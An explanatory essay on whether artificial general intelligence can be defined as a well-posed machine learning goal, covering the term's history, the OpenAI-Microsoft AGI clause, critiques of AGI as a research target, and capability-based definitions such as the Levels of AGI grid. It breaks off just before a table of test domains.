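# Defining artificial general intelligence as a well-posed goal for machine learning

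## What makes a research goal well-posed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that, unlike a chess program, can handle many kinds of problems, including some its builders never had in mind. Researchers agree on roughly that much, but they disagree about which problems count, how well the system must do on them, whom to compare it with, and how much training it may have first. Several companies say they aim to build AGI, so it matters whether anyone could tell that they had succeeded.

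The ambition to build artificial general intelligence is much older than the term. In 1958 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that machines would soon handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind had tackled. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) recounts that most of the field had turned to specific problems by the end of the 1960s, and later turned to those with economic value. In the 1990s, during one of the slumps known as AI winters, people who still talked about thinking machines damaged their reputations. "People thought you were a nutcase," Ben Goertzel, who was one of them, recalled to Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (*Scientific American*, September 2026).

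The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about arms races by Mark Gubrud. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace people in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". They did not have to be conscious. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, who did not know of Gubrud's paper, were editing a book and thought its working title, "Real AI", was too controversial. Shane Legg, who had once worked for Goertzel, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel says he never loved the term. "General" bothered him because every real system will be better at some problems than at others, and "intelligence" because nobody has a totally clear idea what the word means.

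Those doubts did little harm while AGI was a label that united a small community, but they had commercial consequences once the term entered a contract. From 2019, the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI included a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. Willison (2026) traces the clause's history in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. OpenAI's charter defined AGI in terms of economically valuable work, but lawyers need something more concrete. According to a December 2024 news report, the companies had agreed that AGI would exist once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI, and that OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft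 until the panel had done so (OpenAI, 2025). In April 2026, it announced that the payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). That announcement does not mention AGI, and Willison believes the clause is no longer in effect.

The $100 billion test could be checked, since an accountant can verify a profit figure, but it didn't measure generality. A company might earn that much from a narrow product, and a fully general system would earn nothing if its owner gave it away. The panel was certain to reach a verdict, but OpenAI's announcement gave no criteria for reaching one.

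Researchers have had a similar difficulty with no money at stake. Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, collects four verdicts on large language models, which learn by predicting text. One team studied OpenAI's GPT-4 and judged it an early, incomplete AGI. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, believes such models are intelligent and understand language as people do. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, ranked AI systems below a household cat. A fourth view is that there is little reason to expect intelligence from models trained to hit one benchmark after another. Nguyen argues that these researchers use "intelligence" for four different things: performance, behaviour, reasoning and efficiency. Some of their opinions have become less plausible as the models improved, but better models do not remove the ambiguity. When OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI might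 have arrived, Musser could reply that it had arrived years earlier by some older definitions and had not yet arrived by others.

### Hadamard's sense and Mitchell's

The word "well-posed" comes from mathematics. In 1902 Jacques Hadamard set three conditions for a well-posed problem: a solution exists, there is only one, and it changes continuously with the data, so that a small error in the data makes only a small difference to the solution. If you know the temperature along a metal bar now, and what happens at its ends, you can calculate the temperature a minute from now, and this problem meets all three conditions. Calculating the temperature a minute ago is harder. Heat flow smooths out differences, so very different earlier temperatures lead to almost the same present ones, and a tiny measurement error can change the answer enormously. Mathematicians handle such problems by regularisation,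 which means adding an assumption, for instance that the earlier temperature varied smoothly along the bar.

Hadamard's conditions apply to research goals only by analogy, since a goal is not an equation, but the analogy is useful. Existence means that some possible system could meet the goal. If "general" meant equally good at everything, the goal would fail this condition, given Goertzel's remark about real systems. Uniqueness means that the definition gives only one verdict on any given machine. It can't mean that only one machine qualifies, because many different machines might satisfy a good definition of AGI, just as many different bridges can carry ten tonnes.

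People tend to forget the stability condition. Suppose a system succeeds at 90% of office tasks and 20% of hands-on tasks, and the pass mark is 50% overall. If the two kinds of task count equally, the system scores 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 20 = 55% and passes. If office tasks make up only 40% of the total, the same system scores 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 20 = 48% and fails. The new weighting changed the score by only seven points but reversed the verdict. Any sharp threshold has this defect for scores near it, which is a reason to prefer definitions that give a graded measure to those that give only a yes-or-no verdict.

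Machine learning has its own, more practical use of "well-posed". Mitchell (1997), in the textbook *Machine Learning*, defines learning as improving with experience at some task, so a well-posed learning problem specifies a class of tasks T, a performance measure P and a source of experience E. The first chapter uses the example of checkers, where T is playing checkers, P is the percentage of games won, and E is playing practice games. *Machine Learning* (2004), a set of university course slides, includes a driving robot, for which T is driving on a public four-lane highway using vision sensors. Stating the task this precisely makes it clear that a robot that learns to drive on a highway has not thereby learned to drive through a village.

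Mitchell's definition describes a learning problem, but a goal must also specify how high the performance measure P has to go. A checkers program that goes from winning 10% of its games to winning 11% has learned something by his definition, but that doesn't mean the job is finished. A goal must also limit the data, computing power, tools and human help the system can use. A well-posed goal therefore states the tasks, how success is measured, what level is required and which resources are allowed, so that competent judges would agree whether a system has met it.

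Roitblat argues that general intelligence cannot be a well-structured problem in Simon's sense. Such a problem has a definite test for a solution, a set of states leading from the start to the goal, and a set of permitted moves. Chess has all of these. Roitblat says general intelligence cannot, because a generally intelligent system must come up with the moves itself, and because nobody can measure how close any step has brought us to the goal. The first reason seems too broad, since it would also rule out proving a conjecture, where a mathematician can know exactly what would count as a proof without knowing how to find one. The second is harder to dismiss. Without a measure of distance, researchers cannot tell whether their work is bringing them closer to AGI, and a large part of the purpose of a definition is to supply that measure.

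### Filling in "any cognitive task a human can do"

A popular description of AGI is a system that can do any cognitive task a human can. Mitchell defines a well-posed learning problem by its tasks (T), performance measure (P) and training experience (E). The popular description specifies T only roughly, gives part of P and omits E.

T concerns tasks, and a task is anything a system can attempt and a judge can score, from adding two numbers to running a factory. Some tasks are a single question and answer. Others are interactive, and researchers describe these using an environment, which is anything that sends a system observations and rewards and responds to its actions. Examples include a chess opponent, a video game, and an office computer with a boss who replies to email. "Any cognitive task" covers endlessly many tasks of both kinds, so testers have to choose a task distribution, which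 is a set of tasks and the weight each one carries. Gubrud's included mines, factories, aircraft and battle plans. A definition based on paid work would give accountancy a lot of weight and bedtime stories almost none. A psychologist might choose memory and reasoning puzzles that nobody has been paid to solve. A system could do very well on one of these distributions and poorly on another, and the word "any" does not specify which to use. The word "cognitive" helps little, since it is unclear whether it includes repairing a boiler.

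The phrase defines P by what "a human can" do, but it doesn't specify which human. No person can do every task that people can do, so if the comparison is with the best specialist in each field, the system has to outdo every individual who has ever lived, at least in breadth. If the comparison is with an ordinary adult without special training, the bar is far lower. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, separates generality from level of performance, which people tend to confuse here. He told Musser that a pocket calculator is superhuman and narrow, while the first large language models were general and barely articulate. In 2023 he and Peter Norvig declared that AGI had already arrived, which is reasonable if T is wide and the bar for P is low.

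A well-posed goal also specifies how to combine scores across tasks. Read literally, "any" means that the system's worst task decides the result, so a single persistent failure would disqualify a machine that excelled at everything else. Most tests instead use an average, which lets excellent programming make up for incompetence at planning a journey. The goal should also specify how reliably a system must succeed, because whether a system that succeeds once in ten attempts "can" do a task depends on what "can" means.

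The phrase describes what a system can do now but leaves out E, how the system came to be able to do it. Sometimes this is right. A hospital that buys software to read X-rays has little reason to care whether it learned from a thousand images or a hundred million, provided that it reads them correctly. But people often want to use a score to judge how a system will do on tasks that are not on the test, and then E matters a great deal. Roitblat's example is the SAT, the American college entrance test. By the College Board's figures, 20 hours of practice raises a student's score by 115 points, and a language model has had access to far more practice material than any student could memorise in that time. The same score is therefore evidence of different things for the student and the model.

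A puzzle that Roitblat also discusses illustrates the gap. The task is to determine whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover the 62 squares left on a checkerboard after two diagonally opposite corners are removed. One solver might try every arrangement. Another might notice that each domino covers one red square and one black one, but the missing corners were the same colour, so the board has unequal numbers of red and black squares and no arrangement can work. Both methods give the correct answer, so a test that records only answers would score them equally. But the second solver would already know the answer for a larger board, while the first would have to start again.

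### Priors and sample efficiency

If E belongs in the definition, someone has to measure it, and any such measurement needs two ideas. The more familiar is sample efficiency, which is how little data or interaction a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Suppose one checkers program wins 60% of its games after 200 practice games, and another wins 60% after two million. They are equal on P, but the first is ten thousand times more sample-efficient. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, had something like this in mind when he told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason much better. By that standard, a model that must first absorb most of the internet falls short, however well it performs afterwards.

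The comparison between the two checkers programs may still be unfair, because the programmer of the faster one may have written a good deal of checkers strategy into it before its first game. A learner's prior, or inductive bias, is whatever it brings to the data before seeing any of it, and every learner needs one. Given the numbers 1, 2, 4, one learner predicts 8, because the numbers double, and another predicts 7, because the gaps grow by one. Both rules fit the data perfectly, so the data cannot determine which is right. According to the textbook chapter *The ingredients of machine learning*, philosophers knew long before machine learning existed that inferring general rules from particular cases is not a well-posed problem. It lacks the unique solution Hadamard required, and the prior narrows the choice of solutions, as the assumption of smoothness did for the metal bar.

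A learner may do well on little data because it learns well or because somebody has already given it much of the answer, and the two are hard to tell apart in practice. Roitblat lists seventeen things that people contribute to a language model, including the number and type of its layers, the training data, the choice of problems and the wording of the prompt. On his list, the machine contributes only the adjustment of its parameters. Some of the seventeen human contributions belong to the prior, some belong to experience, and a few, such as the prompt, could count as either. Anyone who defines intelligence by efficiency has to decide how to count them.

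The main positions on AGI differ in how they treat the tasks T, the performance measure P and the experience E. Some researchers think no choice of the three deserves to be the goal of a whole field, and would drop the term AGI. Capability-based definitions fix T and P, usually by comparison with human work or human abilities, and allow any E. Other researchers try to avoid picking tasks by hand. They let T be every environment that a computer program could produce, give simpler environments more weight, and take P to be the reward the system collects. A final group includes experience and priors in P, so that a system scores well if it masters new tasks, or finds models that predict new observations, using little experience and prior knowledge.

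## The case that AGI is the wrong goal for AI research

People who think researchers should stop pursuing AGI give different reasons. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, thinks there is nothing to pursue. In a post reproduced in 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025), Vallor compares general intelligence to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed burning things released. Chemists dropped phlogiston when they found a better explanation of fire, and Vallor thinks a richer science can likewise explain whatever general intelligence was supposed to explain.

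*The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) calls AGI a "vague signifier" that lets technology executives collect private and public money while avoiding accountability. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) adds that even "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Its inventors wanted one label for a diverse set of projects, partly to appeal to a funder. These criticisms don't settle whether researchers should aim at AGI, because a term with a disreputable history can still name a sensible goal.

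In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) describe six "traps", or obstacles to choosing research goals well. They claim that talk of AGI makes each trap harder to avoid, but not that it created them.

### The six traps

The trap called the illusion of consensus is that people use the same word, assume they share an aim, and so never argue about the aim. One example came in September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither specified a definition or a test.

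Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, shows that definitions of AGI can disagree about whether the same systems qualify. Aguilera Briones used five families of definitions, with evidence from 2024 and 2025, to judge the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the family based on task performance supported the claim. Three others did not, and the claim could not be judged under the economic family without evidence that machines were replacing workers. One person did all the scoring, so other judges might change a verdict or two, but they would be unlikely to make all five agree.

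Vague goals also make for bad science. Without a definition of AGI, no experiment can show that a method fails to bring it closer, and researchers can describe almost any good result afterwards as a step towards it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite researchers who found that a model could link particular objects to a wider visual context, and offered this as evidence of "imagination". The word is attractive because everyone knows roughly what imagination is in people, but using it doesn't show that the model has the same faculty. The problem is worse when researchers present exploratory work, which looks for ideas, as confirmatory work, which tests an idea fixed in advance.

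The trap of presuming value-neutrality is to treat a decision about what matters as purely technical. Calling a behaviour intelligent partly expresses approval of it, much as calling a person healthy does, so anyone who defines intelligence favours some abilities over others. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give the example of universal intelligence, a measure that adds up rewards over all computable environments. *Unsocial Intelligence*, an earlier survey of AGI definitions by three of them (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart), found that the definitions rest on incompatible values.

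A goal lottery occurs when a goal wins support through luck or incentives rather than merit. The name echoes the "hardware lottery", the idea that deep learning revived in the 2010s largely because hardware good at parallel processing had become widely available. Researchers had neglected deep learning for decades before that, and at one point industry had committed heavily to expert systems, which apply rules written by specialists. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think incentives also explain the appeal of OpenAI's definition of AGI, which centers on outperforming people at economically valuable work. They say the same of the race for top benchmark scores, which bring researchers rewards even when the scores are a poor guide to real use. They are wary even of ARC, a set of puzzles that François Chollet designed to test learning, because media attention encourages people to chase scores on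 it too.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe a "generality debt", similar to the technical debt that programmers take on when a shortcut today makes more work later. Developers incur it when they promise a system that can do anything and so put off deciding what it is for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight things that researchers mean by generality, among them performing many tasks, being trainable for any task, and coping with unfamiliar data. A system can improve in one of these respects without improving in the others. Putting off the decision causes problems when the system has to be tested. Engineers normally test a product under the conditions in which people will use it, but, as Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres have argued, a system advertised as able to act in any environment has no standard operating conditions.

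The remaining trap, normalised exclusion, concerns who chooses the goals. AGI is supposed to affect everyone, yet two companies privately agreed on the $100 billion profit test. Research on this scale also needs computing power that even top universities lack, and AGI's promoters often talk of replacing experts in other fields without consulting them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also cite image-recognition software that misidentified Black people as gorillas, a fault that persisted more than eight years after it was discovered.

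The weakest part of their argument is that much of the evidence isn't specific to AGI. The gorilla scandal began in 2015 with ordinary photo software and had little to do with AGI. Leaderboard-chasing and the confusion of exploration with testing are common throughout machine learning. They show that the traps exist and give plausible reasons why talk of AGI might make them worse, but they do not compare research that aims at AGI with research that doesn't. Researchers who had never heard of AGI might chase leaderboards just as hard. Their argument is stronger for the illusion of consensus and generality debt, which depend directly on the words people use.

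Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state their goals much more specifically, that the field pursue many goals by many approaches, and that more communities and disciplines help choose those goals. They also consider keeping AGI as the goal and defining it better. They concede that *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) arguably escapes some of the traps. That paper proposes graded levels of AGI and separates disagreements about goals from disagreements about predictions and risks. But Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that people usually want AGI as a goal because it offers one vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many goals. They add that the word now carries too much hype for any definition to remove.

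This reply is a large concession, because a well-posed definition of AGI would satisfy the first recommendation. The remaining objection is to making AGI the only or main goal, and a field could define AGI precisely while also working on many other things. They suggest that if the field must have an overarching goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings. That is an excellent reason to do research, but it is even less specific than AGI, and people disagree about what benefits them at least as much as about intelligence.

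### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, do want one guiding goal, but a different one. Their group includes Yann LeCun, who ranked AI systems below a household cat. They start from the claim that people are not general either. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, yet it isn't hard to write a program that beats him, so on their view people are bad at chess and Carlsen is merely much less bad than the rest. Evolution made people good at what they needed for survival, and they feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. (Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that a brain could in principle learn anything computable.)

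Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI along two axes. The first is whether a system can already do tasks or can learn to do them. The second is the scope of those tasks, which can be anything, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. They require a good definition to be feasible, internally consistent and assessable. A feasible goal is one that some system could reach in theory. A consistent definition that claims generality must describe something truly general. An assessable definition has a clear metric of progress and suggests subgoals, which is close to the measure of distance that Roitblat found missing.

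They apply these criteria to rival definitions, from Legg and Hutter's measure over all computable environments to Hendrycks and colleagues' comparison of machines with a well-educated adult, and every one fails.

| Definition, with the name Goldfeder and colleagues attach to it | Failure | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not consistent | Human cognition is not general |
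| Do nearly any cognitive task that humans can do (Hassabis) | Not consistent | Covers only human tasks, and seems to leave out physical ones |
| Acquire new skills efficiently (Chollet) | Not consistent | Chollet himself calls human cognition general only in a limited sense |
| Outperform humans at most economically valuable work (Morris and colleagues) | Not consistent | Covers only tasks with economic worth |
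| Perform a wide range of tasks at or above human level (Morris and colleagues) | Not feasible | Finite resources cannot support so much direct performance |
| Achieve goals in a wide range of environments (Legg and Hutter) | Not feasible | There are too many computable environments |
| Outperform humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | Not assessable | The set of tasks to test keeps growing |

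Goldfeder and colleagues' table of AGI definitions lists the same sentence twice, under two names and with two verdicts. The sentence comes from OpenAI's charter, as Hanna and Bender note, and Morris and colleagues did not propose it. The verdicts need not conflict, because Goldfeder and colleagues say they list only one failure for each definition even when there are several. But the row that credits the sentence to Morris and colleagues does not assess the definition they proposed.

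The claim that Morris and colleagues' definition is impossible to meet is also doubtful. Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* that their level of "competent AGI" requires a system to match the 50th percentile of skilled people on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Half of the skilled people in any job already do that well at it, with finite brains. Combining all those abilities in one machine might take a lot of resources, but nothing in the definition makes it impossible.

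Goldfeder and colleagues object to Legg and Hutter's definition on the grounds that a system with finite energy would have to spread it over infinitely many tasks, leaving almost nothing for each. That follows if every task gets an equal share, but a system could use half its energy on one task, a quarter on the next, an eighth on the third, and so on without ever running out. Legg and Hutter do give simpler environments more weight, and their definition is a scale on which systems can score higher or lower, with no required score. Goldfeder and colleagues make a better objection when they quote Legg and Hutter's admission that practical problems stand between the definition and a usable test.

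The four verdicts of inconsistency depend mostly on the word "general". If those definitions claimed to describe "broad" intelligence instead, the charge would no longer apply, even though their tasks and pass marks would be the same. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that wording matters when a whole field is choosing its goal, because people who believe that humans are general will aim to copy humans. They may be right, but this is a reason to choose a better name.

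### Testing the replacement

Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to aim instead at superhuman adaptable intelligence, or SAI. They formally define an SAI as a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They measure it by how fast it acquires new skills. In their abstract, however, they require only that the system learn to exceed humans at anything *important* that humans can do. These are different targets on their own scope axis, because only the formal definition includes solving crosswords and whistling.

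They say that SAI avoids the problem of feasibility because it requires a system to adapt to tasks, not to perform them all from the start. But their main evidence against general systems is the no-free-lunch theorem, according to which no single learning method is best for every problem. That theorem is already about learning, so it still applies when the goal is to learn tasks rather than perform them. If SAI is feasible, it is because it is restricted to human tasks and useful ones, and most of the definitions in the table have a restriction of that kind too.

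It is also unclear what kind of system would count as an SAI. Goldfeder and colleagues argue for specialists. They think a system that both folds laundry and predicts the shapes of proteins will probably predict those shapes less well than a system built only for that, and they point to the dramatic gains AlphaFold made by concentrating on that one task. Yet their definition describes something that can adapt to any human task, which sounds like a general learner that produces specialists. They also allow that a broad system might match a specialist if it specialises internally, for instance by routing each question to a different part of the model. Even a broad model that beat every specialist would then count as a success for specialisation, so it is hard to see what result would count against their view.

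SAI does worst on assessability, the criterion it was supposed to satisfy most easily. Goldfeder and colleagues say that testing skills one at a time would never end, and that evaluators should measure the speed of adaptation instead. But evaluators can only measure that speed on particular tasks. Suppose one system learns a new board game in 10 hours and a new bookkeeping procedure in 100, while another takes 100 hours to learn the game and 10 to learn the procedure. If the game carries three quarters of the weight, the first system averages 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 100 = 32.5 hours and the second averages 77.5. If bookkeeping carries three quarters, the averages swap. Which system adapts faster therefore depends on which tasks the evaluators choose and how they weight them.

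The choice depends on who decides what is useful, which Goldfeder and colleagues leave open. They admit that they have not defined utility or task importance, mention economic value and societal agreement as candidates, and call the question largely orthogonal to their argument. But it seems central to using their metric outside the human domain. If utility means economic value, SAI inherits much of what they dislike about OpenAI's definition. If it rests on societal agreement, somebody has to run the process for reaching that agreement, which is the problem of inclusion that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues raise.

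Learning speed also depends on priors and earlier practice, as it did for the two checkers programs, so measuring time alone is not enough. Evaluators could account for both on a stated set of tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that a measure of learning can reveal something that a checklist of finished skills misses, but their metric does not yet remove the need for a list.

### Adaptivity as a nearer target

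Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, also puts adaptation first, but treats it as a stage on the way to AGI. Kriuk thinks pursuing AGI directly is premature because any plausible version would require solving several open problems, such as learning from little data, generalising to unfamiliar situations, and acquiring new knowledge without losing old knowledge. Kriuk sees most of these as cases of systems that cannot adapt unless a person steps in, and therefore thinks researchers should work on adaptivity now, whichever definition of AGI is eventually adopted.

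What Kriuk counts is human help. A hyperparameter is a setting that a person chooses for a learning system, such as the size of the steps in which it adjusts itself during training. A system has artificial adaptive intelligence to the extent that it needs no such human choices while still performing competitively across a varied set of tasks. Kriuk turns this into an index:

α = (1 − h / h_max) × ρ

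Here h is the average number of settings that people must choose to use the adaptive system on a task, h_max is the number for a specialised system tuned entirely by hand, and ρ is the adaptive system's performance as a fraction of the specialised system's. If the specialised system needs 50 settings, and the adaptive system needs 5 and performs 95% as well, the index is (1 − 5/50) × 0.95 = 0.855. An adaptive system that needs all 50 settings scores zero regardless of its performance.

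The index has two advantages over SAI's time-based measure. It quantifies some of the human contributions that Roitblat listed, and it includes the task distribution as an explicit input. Kriuk states that a system is adaptive only relative to some distribution of tasks, and that the score also depends on which settings are counted. The choice of settings is a problem because a developer could bundle ten settings into a single menu of presets, which would lower h by nine even though the system had learned nothing new. Kriuk acknowledges that developers could game the count and calls the index crude. It can still show whether one version of a system needs less tuning than the last, provided that the tasks and the list of settings stay the same.

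### Vague or incoherent?

Both replacements for AGI need a choice of tasks, just as AGI does. That weakens the case for replacing the term, but it doesn't answer Vallor, who thinks the concept itself is broken. In June 2026 Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (LawZero, *Geoffrey Irving*), answered this kind of charge by distinguishing vagueness from incoherence. He compared AGI to a region one is driving towards, whose borders blur only as one gets close. While still far away, drivers who would disagree about exactly where the region begins can agree on which road to take.

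Vallor's comparison of AGI to phlogiston works best against the idea that a single faculty inside a mind explains success at everything. Phlogiston failed because nothing in a burning log corresponded to it, and a sharper definition would not have helped. AGI, however, has clear cases on either side of the definition. A pocket calculator does not qualify, and nearly everybody would accept a machine that outdid every specialist at every task, including physical tasks, and learned new ones faster than anyone. Someone can doubt that a single faculty exists and still ask whether a machine can do most jobs, or learn most skills, by whatever mixture of means.

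An earlier post, *Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near*, used a similar comparison to make a stronger claim, that disagreement over whether AGI has arrived shows it is very close. In the post's example, people planning a trip to New York agree that they need plane tickets, and only later argue about whether they meant the state or the city, Brooklyn or Broadway. A commenter replied that people also disagree about what the Second Coming will look like. The reply is fair, since people can disagree about a badly specified idea however far they are from realizing it. But Irving's point that a vague term can still give directions does not depend on the post's inference.

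Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, has a similar view of AGI but draws the opposite practical conclusion. In 2026 Toner called AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. The term was useful when all AI was narrow and far from any of them. Today's systems have such uneven abilities that they meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others', so the term no longer identifies a clear target. Toner would rather name particular milestones, such as AI research that runs without people, or AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips. Irving and Toner can both be right, because a vague definition is much less of a problem when choosing a research direction than when judging whether AGI has been achieved.

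The driving comparison assumes that the definitions lie in roughly the same direction, and critics have a point in disputing this. Aguilera Briones argues that the leading definitions measure different quantities rather than giving rival estimates of the same one. A laboratory that wants a machine to perform every valuable job has good reason to train it on examples of every valuable job. A laboratory that wants a machine to learn new jobs from very little experience has to leave some of those jobs out of training so that it can test whether the machine can learn them. The two laboratories would therefore make different choices about training data from the start, long before either came close to AGI.

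## Definitions by what a system can do

Under a capability-based definition of AGI, a laboratory that trains its machine on examples of every valuable job is working towards AGI. People who favour such definitions mostly care about what AI will do to the world. A clerk replaced by a machine loses the job regardless of how the machine learned bookkeeping. Outsiders can also test performance by setting a task and judging the result, even if the developer keeps its training data secret.

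The same reasoning applies to dangers. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes AGI from several kinds of AI defined by what they could do. For example, pandemic AI could engineer and produce a new pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and recursive AI could carry out all AI research without people. Such systems might arrive before AGI, so a government worried about pandemics shouldn't wait to act until it's settled whether AGI exists.

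### From making coffee to holding a job

Researchers have often looked for a single task that would show whether a system has AGI. *What is AGI?*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies advanced AI, gives four candidates in what seemed to be increasing order of difficulty. The first is a version of Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a program has to convince half the judges that it is human during 30 minutes of free conversation. The second is the coffee test, which Ben Goertzel and colleagues suggested in 2012. A robot has to enter an average American house and work out how to make coffee, including finding the coffee and discovering what the machine's buttons do. The third requires a robot to enrol at a university, take classes as people do and earn a degree.

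A machine may be able to do any single task by a narrow method. In 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues thought that a successful chess machine would have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. As late as 1976 the statistician I. J. Good expected grandmaster-level chess to bring machines very close to "ultra-intelligence". Chess programs later beat the best human players but could do almost nothing else. MIRI gives another example, Google's driverless cars, which navigated partly by using precise maps that Google had already made of almost every road. Similarly, a robot that had practised in ten thousand American kitchens might pass the coffee test but be unable to work in a laundry.

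The employment test, the hardest of the four candidates, avoids this by using many tasks. Nils Nilsson, one of AI's founding researchers, proposed that machines with human-level intelligence should be able to do the jobs people are employed to do. He later required only that they have the potential to automate those jobs, partly because many of the jobs would disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did. MIRI suggests fixing a list of important jobs and setting a vocational exam for each, like the written and driving exams for a commercial driver's licence. It admits that this is a little unfair, since probably no human could pass all the exams.

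Anyone who defines AGI purely by present capabilities should accept a bundle of narrow programs, one for each job on the list, if it passes every exam. Its effect on accountants and lorry drivers would be the same as that of a more elegant machine. MIRI says that a "Kludge AI" assembled from the best narrow programs would not have general intelligence, because it might be unable to apply what it had learned in one field to another. This limitation would matter when a new kind of job appeared and the bundle had no program for it. A capability-based definition can allow for this by including "learn an unfamiliar job" in the list of tasks.

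### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's April 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This resembles Nilsson's test but is stricter, since the systems must do the work better than people, not just do it. The charter does not specify how to measure "most". Suppose that office workers make up 40% of a country's workforce and earn 60% of its wages, and that a system outperforms all of them but cannot do any hands-on job. The system outperforms people at most economically valuable work if work is measured by wages, but not if it is measured by number of workers.

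The economic value of work also depends on what machines can do. Once software can do bookkeeping very cheaply, bookkeeping is no longer worth much, so a system could reduce the value of the work it does well by doing it. Economists sometimes solve a similar problem in measuring inflation by fixing a basket of goods in a base year. Using the jobs and wages of a base year would make the charter's definition much easier to test.

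For a time, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft reportedly used the $100 billion profit threshold instead. In October 2025, the companies announced an expert panel to verify AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel did so or through 2030, whichever came first. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI independently. If it used OpenAI's technology to do this before AGI was officially declared, it had to stay within a limit on computing power.

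In February 2026 the companies stated jointly that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed. Two months later they amended the agreement. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and OpenAI will pay Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue as before through 2030, up to a total cap. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported that the AGI clause was gone, which Willison had inferred from the wording. Dates and a cap on payments are much easier to check than the arrival of AGI. The change doesn't prove that a workable definition was impossible, because the companies were also renegotiating other terms, including which cloud providers OpenAI could use. But they said they wanted more predictability, and a payment schedule that depended on a panel's view of AGI offered very little.

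### A grid of performance and generality

The charter combines performance, breadth, and autonomy in one sentence. Morris and colleagues separated them in *Levels of AGI*. Their grid has a row for each level of performance, with one column for narrow systems and another for general ones. They measure performance against adults who have the relevant skill, so they would compare a system's English writing only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. Without this restriction, almost any program that translates Finnish into Japanese would outperform the median adult, who cannot do it at all.

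| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Smart speakers | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
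| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None |

A sixth row, level 0, covers things that involve no AI, such as a pocket calculator. To reach a level in the general column, a system must perform at that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, which include learning new skills. A "competent AGI" could therefore be superhuman at some things and poor at a few others. Autonomy has a separate scale, so a system that prepared tax returns brilliantly could still rank as an expert even if a person had to approve each one. Like Nilsson in his later version, Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it could do, whether or not anyone has put it to work.

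The grid makes any single threshold less likely to be decisive, because a system that narrowly misses one level still reaches the level below. But Morris and colleagues do not specify which tasks belong in the wide range or what proportion of them counts as "most". They suggest a benchmark to which researchers would keep adding new tasks. Until someone chooses the tasks, two careful judges could place the same system at different levels without either making a mistake.

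### Ten abilities from human psychology

Hendrycks and colleagues did choose the tasks. They require an AGI to at least match a well-educated adult in both range and skill, and they take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists developed this theory over more than a century by giving people many different tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people did well. Each group suggests a broad ability, such as reasoning or working memory. Most major intelligence tests now follow the theory to some extent. Kevin McGrew, who helped develop the theory, is one of the paper's 33 authors.

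They drew ten domains from the theory and gave each one 10% of the total. The table gives an example test for each domain, with two OpenAI models' scores out of ten.

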